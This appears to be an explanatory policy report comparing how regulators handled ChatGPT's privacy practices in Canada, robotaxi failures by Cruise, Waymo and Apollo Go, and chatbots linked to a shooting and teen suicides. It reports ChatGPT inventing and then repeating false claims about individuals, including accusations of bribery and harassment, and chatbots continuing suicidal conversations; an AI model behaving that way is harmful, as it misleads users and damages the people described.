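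The investigators questioned OpenAI in writing and interviewed employees in San Francisco, at the federal office and online. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, in the federal commissioner's technical laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had taken part in a research project and repeated the error when the investigators asked it to confirm.

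More than 99% of the data OpenAI used in the first stage of training came from the public internet, including social media and discussion forums. The commissioners concluded that OpenAI had collected far too much, including information about people's health, political views and children. OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT without a finished policy for deleting personal data and without measuring how accurate the chatbot was about individuals. News reports had described ChatGPT falsely accusing people of bribery and sexual harassment.

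### One set of facts, four outcomes

All four offices found that OpenAI had broken the law. They disagreed about whether its later changes were enough:

| Commissioner | Outcome | Power to issue binding orders |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Resolved on all issues, if OpenAI keeps its promises | No; has to ask the Federal Court |
| British Columbia | Unresolved, because of consent | Yes |
| Alberta | Unresolved, because of consent | Yes |
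| Quebec | Purposes, individual rights and responsibility resolved on conditions; consent and retention unresolved; no finding on openness or accuracy | Yes, and can impose fines |

The main disagreement is about information that OpenAI copied from public websites. PIPEDA allows "implied consent", which the federal commissioner interpreted flexibly. He accepted that OpenAI could rely on it for future models, because people now know more about how companies train AI and OpenAI filters out much of the personal information.

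The laws of British Columbia and Alberta are more specific about consent that a person hasn't openly expressed. It counts only in defined circumstances, for example if the person voluntarily gave the company the information for an obvious purpose, or received notice and had a chance to refuse. Somebody who described an illness on a forum in 2015 neither gave that information to OpenAI nor received notice and a chance to refuse. Better filters can't change that, so the two commissioners concluded that the company hadn't obtained consent for its scraped data and couldn't obtain it.

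Quebec's commission objected on other grounds. It wanted OpenAI to check whether people knew that others could collect what they posted, and to stop using conversations for training unless users opted in. It made no finding about accuracy because Quebec's accuracy rule applies only when a company uses information to make a decision about somebody. A false accusation of bribery could therefore violate the federal and Alberta accuracy rules but not Quebec's.

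These differences help reveal mistakes in the rules. If British Columbia and Alberta are interpreting their laws correctly, a company can hardly offer a modern chatbot there without breaking them, which would affect more than ten million people. Either the provincial laws are too strict for this technology or the federal interpretation lets companies take too much. A single national law would have given Canada one answer and less reason to question it.

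However, the four offices shared one body of evidence, so their outcomes are not four independent checks of the facts. Much of the evidence on OpenAI's newer models came from the company, and the laboratory tests covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To judge the new filter for personal information, the federal commissioner relied on OpenAI's description and internal evaluation results. If those evaluations missed a kind of personal information, all four offices could miss it too. A small independent test of the filter would have reduced this risk more than adding a fifth commissioner to read the same documents.

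### What OpenAI changed, and who could force it

By the time the report appeared, OpenAI had adopted a formal policy on keeping and deleting personal data, begun publishing tests of accuracy about people, and added web searches with links that let users check some answers. It had also retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The company said it had trained its current ChatGPT models with the new filter.

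OpenAI still disputed most of the findings but promised further steps. Within three months, it was to warn people using ChatGPT without an account, before their first message, that it might use their conversations for training. Within six months, by 6 November 2026, it was to test a protection for the young relatives of public figures and make it easier for users to read the data it holds about them. It also agreed to send the commissioners quarterly progress reports with evidence.

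These promises fall short of what the commissioners originally recommended. They had asked OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources full of personal information, such as social media, and to remove unlawfully collected information from its models or prove that it couldn't. They had also wanted ChatGPT to link to a source for personal information, or mark the facts it had no source for. ChatGPT does this only when web search is active.

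Three of the four commissioners, those of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec, could have issued orders in the ChatGPT case, but none did so with the report. Quebec's commission said it would consider further action after watching what OpenAI does. All three had earlier used this power against Clearview AI, a company that built a facial recognition database from photos on the internet. A joint investigation found the practice illegal in February 2021. The federal commissioner could only recommend changes, but the three provinces ordered Clearview to comply that December.

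The federal commissioner was the only one without the power to issue orders, and also the only one to treat the whole case as resolved. The wording of the laws is enough to explain this. But the federal commissioner also had another reason to accept the company's promises, because the failure of Bill C-27 meant that the alternative was to start again in court.

### Were three years too long?

GPT-3.5 was the main model behind ChatGPT for much of its first year and a half. The joint investigation had been running for 14 months without a finding when OpenAI retired the model, and the report came 22 months later. The investigation did not protect people in time from the accusations GPT-3.5 invented about them.

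The delay mattered less for the practices behind the model. OpenAI still trains on data from the public internet, so findings about consent and collection remain relevant to its current products. OpenAI also made some of the improvements before the report, in response to preliminary findings. It's hard to know how much credit the commissioners deserve, because OpenAI faced regulators in other countries too and had commercial reasons to add web search. Of the changes, the filter and the retention policy most closely match the commissioners' concerns.

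Sharing the work gave three provincial offices access to the federal laboratory and to interviews that each might have struggled to arrange alone. OpenAI had to answer one set of investigators, and it couldn't easily tell each province that another was already handling the problem. A joint investigation also reduces free-riding, because every office has to put its name to a conclusion.

Whether cooperation caused the delay is less clear. Four offices had to agree on a long report, and OpenAI challenged their authority as well as their conclusions. But the laboratory tests ended two years before publication, and a federal investigation without the provinces would still have had to hear the company's objections and negotiate remedies. Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, before the Canadian investigation began, and the company restored ChatGPT there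 about a month later after adding privacy information and controls. The power to issue an early order probably explains more of the difference in speed than the number of regulators. A quick order can also protect users during a long investigation.

The rules haven't changed. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, Philippe Dufresne (2026) called on Parliament to modernize the federal privacy law, and Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, also said that legislators needed to update privacy laws. Until they do, if another company trains a chatbot on Canadians' old forum posts, the federal commissioner could accept its safeguards while British Columbia and Alberta consider the same model unlawful.

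## Who found the fault and stopped the cars when robotaxis failed?

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, usually fail in front of witnesses, whereas Canada's privacy commissioners needed three years and a laboratory to establish what OpenAI had done with people's data. Three robotaxi failures since 2023 left enough evidence to show who knew what and when. They involved Cruise in San Francisco, Waymo in Atlanta and Austin, and Baidu's Apollo Go in Wuhan.

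### Who can take a robotaxi off the road

Unlike Germany's motor transport authority, no American federal agency approves robotaxis before they go on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a defect afterwards and order a recall. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and the cars can keep working while the company prepares it.

States decide whether the cars may operate. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for its driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Each agency can suspend its own permit, but cities don't issue permits for the cars. In August 2023, the commission let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco. KQED reported that the city attorney asked the commission to reconsider and was still waiting for a reply when Cruise's cars came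 off the road. Texas required no state permit until late May 2026.

In China, cities run the permit system under national rules from 2021. Xiamen's draft rules, 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), divide the work among three city agencies. The industry bureau coordinates, the transport bureau oversees commercial trips, and the traffic police issue temporary number plates and handle accidents. These are local pilots, so national ministries can tell every city to stop issuing permits.

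### Cruise in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing and threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit the woman and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with the Public Utilities Commission. The firm interviewed no regulators, so its account of the disputed meetings comes mostly from one side.

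| Date and time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 p.m. | The crash |
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | A Cruise director writes in a channel with 77 employees that the car may have moved with the woman underneath |
| 3 October, 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 employees attend a crisis meeting, where staff discuss the dragging |
| 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA, but the video cuts out |
| 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the DMV; the two later disagree about what the video showed |
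| 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 6 October | *Forbes* reports the dragging |
| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video |
| 16 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |

Cruise had the evidence first. The car's full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system alerted nobody until 6:28. A contractor at the scene also photographed a trail of blood, and the pictures were in the company's database by 2:23. Senior leaders knew about the dragging when they met at 6:45, but decided not to correct what Cruise had already told the press. Its press officers kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. The law firm attributed this to a fixation on early news stories that blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan.

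Cruise planned to play the full video for officials and wait for questions. The same director presented it to the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, and Cruise's staff recalled connection problems in all three meetings. At least two participants in the NHTSA meeting said he also paused the video after the impact to take questions and never resumed it. His colleagues had prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved again, but no one asked and Cruise's staff didn't bring it up.

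City, federal and state officials therefore missed the same information that morning, because they all depended on one presenter with a bad connection. Inviting more agencies to the same calls would have added very little. A separate meeting on 3 October, where the video worked, was more useful. Cruise's employees said that San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department saw the whole video there and discussed the dragging. None of those agencies could suspend a state permit. By the next day Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, had heard about the dragging and told the *Forbes* reporter.

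The DMV could suspend the permit, but it says that the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. It learned about the dragging from another government agency, probably by 10 October, when it asked Cruise for footage that continued until the police told the company to disable the car. On 13 October Cruise showed the DMV a longer video that lacked the clearest camera angles. The DMV insisted on the original 45-second version and received it that day.

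Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to show the DMV the full video, and that the evidence didn't establish intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In Cruise's favour, NHTSA received the full video less than three hours after its briefing, and Cruise had little to gain by hiding the dragging from one agency and revealing it to another.

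Other evidence in Cruise's filing is less favorable to the company. One Cruise employee at the DMV meeting agreed with the DMV that the full video was not shown, and a search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Other employees recalled hearing colleagues express relief that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, which were supposed to include "post-crash details" under NHTSA's rules. A paralegal prepared both reports with little supervision. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission makes the law firm's charitable interpretation harder to accept.

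Cruise's cars were not forced to stop until 22 days after the crash, when the DMV suspended the company's permits. The DMV had received the full video 11 days earlier. NHTSA had it within about 16 hours of the crash but took another 13 days to open an investigation. On 3 October Cruise's engineers had asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the software. The chief executive called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", and the cars stayed on the road, where any of them might have dragged somebody else.

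California's order legally applied only in California. The Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's passenger permit, and within two days the company paused its driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a crash. Its driverless passenger service never returned, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Unlike in the medical chatbot example, the early regional ban led to a nationwide pause without any other state having to act.

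Cruise published an engineering firm's analysis of the crash in January 2024. The firm found that the software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying still. The case also exposed a possible gap in state reporting. Cruise believed California required written crash reports only for cars with a testing permit, and this car had the more advanced permit for regular service. The DMV proposed fuller reporting rules for robotaxi companies in April 2025.

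### Waymo and the school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025 some robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo's robotaxis were covering about two million miles a week by then.

| Date | What happened |
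|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software that it later recalls |
| September 2025 | An Atlanta television station broadcasts video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes installing a software fix |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving there while children board and leave buses; Waymo refuses |
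| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). Companies must report crashes that cause injury or damage to NHTSA, but they don't have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Given how far the fleet was driving, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. The recalled software dated from 20 August, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, and a release on 5 November replaced it. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles between the two releases.

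Austin's school district supplied most of the evidence. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) put the district's count at 20 violations by 1 December, compared with six in Atlanta. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have cameras that record passing cars, while Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a violation. The higher count therefore doesn't mean that Waymo drove worse in Austin. Koopman also asks whether Waymo failed to notice the fault or knew about it and didn't fix it. Waymo has the records needed to answer this.

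The district could issue a citation for each violation, but it couldn't order the cars off the road. A 2017 Texas law bars the state's political subdivisions, which include school districts, from regulating automated vehicles. The law prevents each town from writing its own rules for cars that regularly cross town boundaries, but it also meant that the district, which had the best evidence, could only ask Waymo to stop. The state had no permit to suspend at the time, and Koopman found no sign of a state penalty. He notes that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

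Waymo argued that its cars were much safer than human drivers overall, with twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. If stopping them put more human drivers on the road, a ban could cause more injuries than it prevented. This is a good argument against removing the cars from Austin altogether, but the district asked Waymo to stop them only during the hours when children board and leave buses. If that takes four hours of each school day, the request covered 20 of the week's 168 hours, or 12%. Koopman adds that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or kept the cars away from buses.

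Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December, two days after NHTSA sent it a letter demanding more information. The recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped for a bus and then started again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. All the affected cars already had the new software when the recall was announced. An advantage of software recalls is that a fault that appears in Atlanta can be fixed in every city within days. But the fix has to work, and the school district had already reported five more incidents in November, after the updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

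The incident on 12 January shows why new driving software might not be enough. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order a company to do anything, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

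The human check was meant to make the car safer, but in this case it overrode a correct decision. It may have prevented other mistakes that nobody recorded, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that Waymo should remove it. But an investigation of the software alone would have missed the problem. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman expected its full report to take one to two years, so it may not appear until 2028.

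NHTSA opened a new inquiry 11 months after the recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the fix. The article still gives Austin's total as 19, one fewer than the district had counted by 1 December 2025, so the number of later violations is unclear.

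Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The absence of citations is encouraging in Austin, where cameras would probably record a violation, but it is much weaker evidence in cities whose buses have no cameras. If the fault did end in March, the federal inquiry into the failed fix began about eight months later and could not have protected anyone from it.

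### Apollo Go in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Bloomberg, citing Chinese media, reported that more than 100 cars stopped, while a column on 凤凰网 estimated 80 to 100. Members of the public called the police, who announced that a system fault was the likely cause. The police reported no injuries, but the column mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

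| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | The cars stop |
| 1 April | Apollo Go's customer service confirms that it has suspended rides throughout Wuhan |
| 2 April | Wuhan's transport bureau says it will publish the findings of an investigation |
| 14 April | Three national ministries order safety checks by local authorities |
| 29 April | Bloomberg reports that China has frozen new robotaxi permits |
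| Late June | The industry-wide review ends, according to Bloomberg's sources |
| July | Bloomberg reports that some cities are issuing permits again |
| August | People in some outer districts of Wuhan can hail Apollo Go cars again |
| November | Local officials say the cars are testing on roads ahead of a phased commercial return |

Passengers and other drivers noticed the failure at once, and the police knew the same evening. Because the failure was impossible to hide, it provides little evidence of how well Chinese regulators find faults. It is less clear who stopped the service. Apollo Go's customer service announced the suspension the next day, and Bloomberg later described the service as suspended while local authorities investigated. Officials may have ordered the suspension, or the company may have acted first and then needed permission to return.

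The national response took two weeks. Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports that the ministries responsible for industry, police and transport jointly launched a nationwide self-inspection campaign. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who said that officials from cities with robotaxis or pilots attended a meeting, and that regulators had stopped issuing new permits, so companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. The Standard noted that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the freeze, and the ministries didn't respond to questions.

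The freeze appears to have been real, because Bloomberg's sources later also said that cities were gradually granting permits again, as reported in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Momenta, another self-driving company, received one of the first new permits, for trials in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. Cities could still prepare for expansion during the freeze. On 6 May, for example, three agencies in Chongqing issued rules for testing automated cars on motorways.

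A nationwide freeze reaches much further than a suspension in one American state, but this one applied to expansion rather than to cars already on the road. Apollo Go's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide kept operating. The suspension of existing rides covered only Wuhan, and Baidu reported that its fully driverless orders in Shenzhen grew by about 170% in the third quarter, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). If the fault was in a system that several cities shared, stopping the cars only in Wuhan might have left passengers elsewhere exposed to it.

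The freeze also restricted companies whose cars hadn't failed. This could be sensible, since a rival that depends on a similar remote system might fail in the same way, or it could be a mistake that delayed careful companies' expansion by about three months. China had frozen permits before, in late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. A national government that can stop new permits can therefore do so for political reasons as well as safety ones, and no city can test whether a different policy would have worked better while a freeze is in force.

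Nobody has officially explained the outage. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings, but in September 金融科技日报 (2026) reported in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes. A 虎嗅网 article of 27 November covers the suspension and the planned return but gives no cause. The 凤凰网 column attributes the failure to a broken connection between the cars and Baidu's remote servers, which triggered a safety procedure that stopped each car where it was. This fits what passengers saw, but neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed it.

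China may still change the rule. In June drafters finished a compulsory national standard that would require a self-driving system to handle a lost connection without remote help. The standard still needed final approval. If the unofficial explanation of the outage is correct, the standard covers the fault that caused it. But the drafters finished only 11 weeks after the outage, so they had probably started before it.

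Apollo Go's return to service in Wuhan has been slow and slightly confusing. In early August, 凤凰网 reported that people could hail the cars in three districts. Users in one of them then waited a long time without finding a car, according to 金融科技日报. By late November, local officials were describing road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial service. Eight months after the outage, Apollo Go had not fully resumed business in the city.

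### How the three responses compare

| | Cruise | Waymo | Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | One woman dragged and seriously injured | At least 26 recorded violations by early December 2025; no reported injuries | About 100 cars stalled; police reported no injuries |
| Who noticed first | The company | Outsiders, unless Waymo already knew | Passengers and other drivers |
| Time until an authority able to act knew | About 16 hours for NHTSA to receive the video; up to 11 days for the DMV | Up to 58 days after the faulty software's release | The same evening |
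| Time until a binding stop | 22 days | None | Possibly one day, if officials ordered the suspension |
| Reach | California by order, then the whole fleet by the company's choice | Every affected car, but violations continued | Rides in Wuhan; new permits nationwide |
| Public explanation | Detailed, after about four months | Partial; NTSB still investigating | No official cause by late November |
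| Change of rules | DMV proposed fuller reporting | None yet on school buses | National standard awaiting approval |

The American cases support the argument for redundancy, but the useful additional information often came from people without any power over robotaxis. A school district used its cameras to find problems that NHTSA couldn't find from crash reports, and another agency told the DMV what Cruise hadn't made clear. The investigation that NHTSA opened on 16 October 2023 also covered two incidents that had appeared only on social media. These sources were useful because they didn't rely on the company's account. But independent regulators also have to share what they find, and on 3 October San Francisco's police apparently didn't tell the DMV about the dragging.

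The days in the table can't be compared directly, because a regulator has more reason to act immediately when a company's cars are blocking main roads than when one car passes a bus without hitting anyone. A suspension in Wuhan was also easy to justify, since the cars had already stopped working. The DMV had to decide whether a rare accident, started by a human driver, was serious enough to justify shutting down a whole service. Its officials acted partly because they believed Cruise had misled them. If Cruise had explained the dragging on the first morning, the DMV might have acted sooner, or it might have let the cars continue with a software fix.

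The cases differ more clearly in how much the public learned. Within four months of the Cruise crash, anyone could read an hour-by-hour account of the company's failures, including messages that embarrassed its executives. Publishing the cause of a failure lets competitors check their own cars and residents judge whether officials did enough. Chinese regulators may have shared the cause of the Wuhan outage privately with Pony.ai and WeRide, in which case secrecy did less damage to safety. Centralization doesn't explain the silence well, because a central government can publish accident reports, and in this case a city bureau had made the promise to publish. Weak courts and limits on the press are at least as plausible as explanations.

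All three failures were also visible from the street, so they can't show how either country would handle a fault that leaves no stalled car, injured person or bus camera recording.

Comparing California with Texas is more informative because they share a federal safety agency, a free press and independent courts. California's DMV could suspend a robotaxi company's permit, and did so after 22 days. Texas had no permit to suspend when Waymo's cars were passing buses, so Austin's school district could only send Waymo a letter, which the company was free to refuse. Since late May 2026 the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles has been able to suspend a robotaxi company whose cars endanger the public, so the district can take its evidence there if Austin's cameras record another series of violations.

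## Who acted when chatbots were linked to violence, suicide and abusive images?

Often only the user and the company that stores it can see a chatbot conversation. If the conversation contains a warning, officials depend on the company, a relative or a journalist to tell them, as they did with a mass shooting in Canada and several suicides. By contrast, xAI's chatbot Grok publicly posted many of the sexualized pictures it made of real people.

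### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. Its automated system had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit that Bond (2026) describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The company didn't tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) named her.

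| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the first account |
| 10 February 2026 | The attack |
| 11 February | OpenAI meets British Columbia's officials, as already planned, and doesn't mention the account |
| 12 February | OpenAI asks the province for a contact at the RCMP |
| 24 February | Four federal ministers question OpenAI in Ottawa |
| 26 February | News outlets report OpenAI's letter promising changes |
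| 29 April | The first victims' families sue OpenAI in California |
| 10 June | The federal government introduces Bill C-34 |
| 2 September | Thirty more people who were at the school sue |
| 21 September | British Columbia sues OpenAI |

British Columbia itself disclosed that OpenAI had not mentioned any concerns at the 11 February meeting, as The Canadian Press reported in *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). By then, *The Wall Street Journal* had revealed that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the authorities months before the attack. Premier David Eby said that police were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by AI companies, according to a British Columbia government statement.

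In June 2025, OpenAI's rule was to contact police only if it saw "credible and imminent planning", and it concluded that the account did not meet that standard. The plaintiffs allege that its investigators saw a credible threat and recommended calling the RCMP. According to the September complaints, the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that this was false and that public relations played no part in such decisions. No court has tested either version.

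Within two days of meeting the ministers, OpenAI had loosened its rule for reporting accounts to police. It wrote that it would now report the same account, and promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, CP24 reported. The change came quickly, 16 days after the attack, but it was voluntary. OpenAI can change the threshold again, and outsiders can't easily check how it applies the new one. Eby called the change "cold comfort" and asked for a national minimum threshold for all AI companies.

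### When only the company knows

The RCMP, the province and the federal government could all have responded if OpenAI had warned them about the account in June 2025. None of them knew about it, and neither did the four privacy commissioners who were investigating ChatGPT together at the time. Whether Canada had one national regulator or twenty regional ones, they would not have known without a report from OpenAI.

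A legal duty to report could have changed this. Giansante notes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that Canada had no such duty for AI companies, although banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals must report some dangerous patients. The federal or provincial government might have created one. British Columbia, for example, already requires hospitals to report gunshot wounds to the police. But the province wanted Canada-wide reporting thresholds so that companies would follow the same rule everywhere (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

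China has had a version of this duty since 2023. Its Interim Measures on generative AI require a provider that finds a user doing something illegal to act against the user, keep records and tell the authorities. It's unclear whether violent fantasies typed into a chatbot would count as illegal. The duty also covers political speech that is legal in Canada. It doesn't depend on centralization, since a federation could pass a narrower version.

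The main objection to mandatory reporting is that it puts private conversations in police files. The law professor Michael Geist makes this argument and would rather require companies to publish their reporting policies. False alarms are another problem. Suppose ten million Canadians use a chatbot and 20 of them are planning an attack. If the company reports 80% of the planners and one in 10,000 of the other users, the police receive 16 real warnings and about 1,000 false ones. They could probably investigate a thousand reports a year. If the company reports one in 1,000 of the other users, the police receive about 10,000 false warnings, and people with frightening thoughts might stop seeking help.

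These numbers matter less for an account that trained reviewers had already picked out. Still, a call to the police might not have prevented the attack. Giansante notes that the authorities are also examining mental health support and the shooter's access to weapons at home.

OpenAI still controlled much of the evidence after the attack. It refused to give British Columbia the shooter's conversations, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). Eby says the police have them. The province then sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging negligence. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the province sued there because OpenAI made its decision in the United States.

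OpenAI wants the victims' cases heard in Canada. It argues that a California court cannot summon the police officers, doctors and school officials who know about the causes of the attack, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The witnesses to the shooter's life are in British Columbia, while most witnesses to OpenAI's decision are in California, so either court will find some of the evidence harder to obtain. An earlier attempt at mediation collapsed, and Eby blamed OpenAI for leaving the talks, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

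### What Bill C-34 would change

The federal government's main response is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure themselves or someone else, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Operators would also have to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage violence or suicide, pose as doctors, or manipulate users into attachments that isolate them.

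The bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would make each operator submit a "digital safety plan" that includes its criteria, "if any", for notifying police and the number of times it did so. It would not require anyone to notify police, and an operator without criteria could comply by saying it has none. A review after five years would consider whether to make notification compulsory.

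Under these rules, ChatGPT would have had to break off Van Rootselaar's conversation and suggest a crisis service. A regulator would have known OpenAI's general threshold for contacting the police. The regulator probably wouldn't have known about her, because the plans cover the cases that a company reports to police, and OpenAI, perhaps mistakenly, didn't report hers. Later regulations could fix this by requiring companies to count the accounts that their reviewers considered reporting but didn't.

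The bill's protection for employees may be more useful. Staff could complain to the new regulator about a company's safety measures and ask it to keep their identity secret. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill wouldn't limit this channel to employees who work on catastrophic risk. However, OpenAI's decision not to call the police wouldn't have broken the bill's rules, so an employee who disagreed with it would have had to complain about some other failing.

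C-34 would also centralize much of Canada's AI oversight in a Digital Safety Commission, which would issue guidance, audit companies, handle complaints, order changes and impose penalties of up to 3% of global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, considers the chatbot duties reasonable but objects that later regulations will decide which services they cover. The definition covers systems capable of simulating a human-like relationship, which he thinks would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unless regulations exempt them.

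The provinces would still matter because they run most of the services that troubled users need. Ottawa can't ensure, for example, that a local clinic has a counsellor for a teenager referred by a chatbot. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a hospital doctor told the parliamentary committee that the law should be part of a wider effort on education and mental health care, both provincial responsibilities.

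By early December 2026, the committee had one day of public testimony left, with amendments to follow in the new year. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said he was open to "reasonable" changes (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). Most of the argument is about a different part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that, by the government's own estimates, it would take another 12 to 18 months or more after the bill passes to have a working regulator. If the bill became law in March 2027, the Commission might therefore be ready between March and September 2028, more than two years after the shooting. Sharma said the bill couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted (*B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite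 shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, The Canadian Press, 2026). In September she also asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (*B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, The Canadian Press, 2026).

### Suicide and emotional dependence

Relatives made the best-known suicides public. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after becoming attached to a character on the companion service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents found that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They sued OpenAI in August 2025.

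OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and argued that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, it casts doubt on lawmakers' usual remedy, which is to make chatbots refer people to crisis services. A referral does little if the user can dismiss it and the chatbot then continues the same conversation. C-34's requirement to interrupt the conversation looks like an improvement, provided the user can't resume it a minute later.

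State Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, in January 2025, soon after the first of these lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, two months after a similar law in New York. The California law requires any company offering a companion chatbot to have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referrals to crisis services. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

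SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A right to sue suits harms that relatives tend to discover first, because the family doesn't have to persuade an official to take the case. It also means that enforcement usually starts only after someone has been hurt. From July 2027, companies must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that a chatbot has become better at recognizing distress or that more of its users are distressed.

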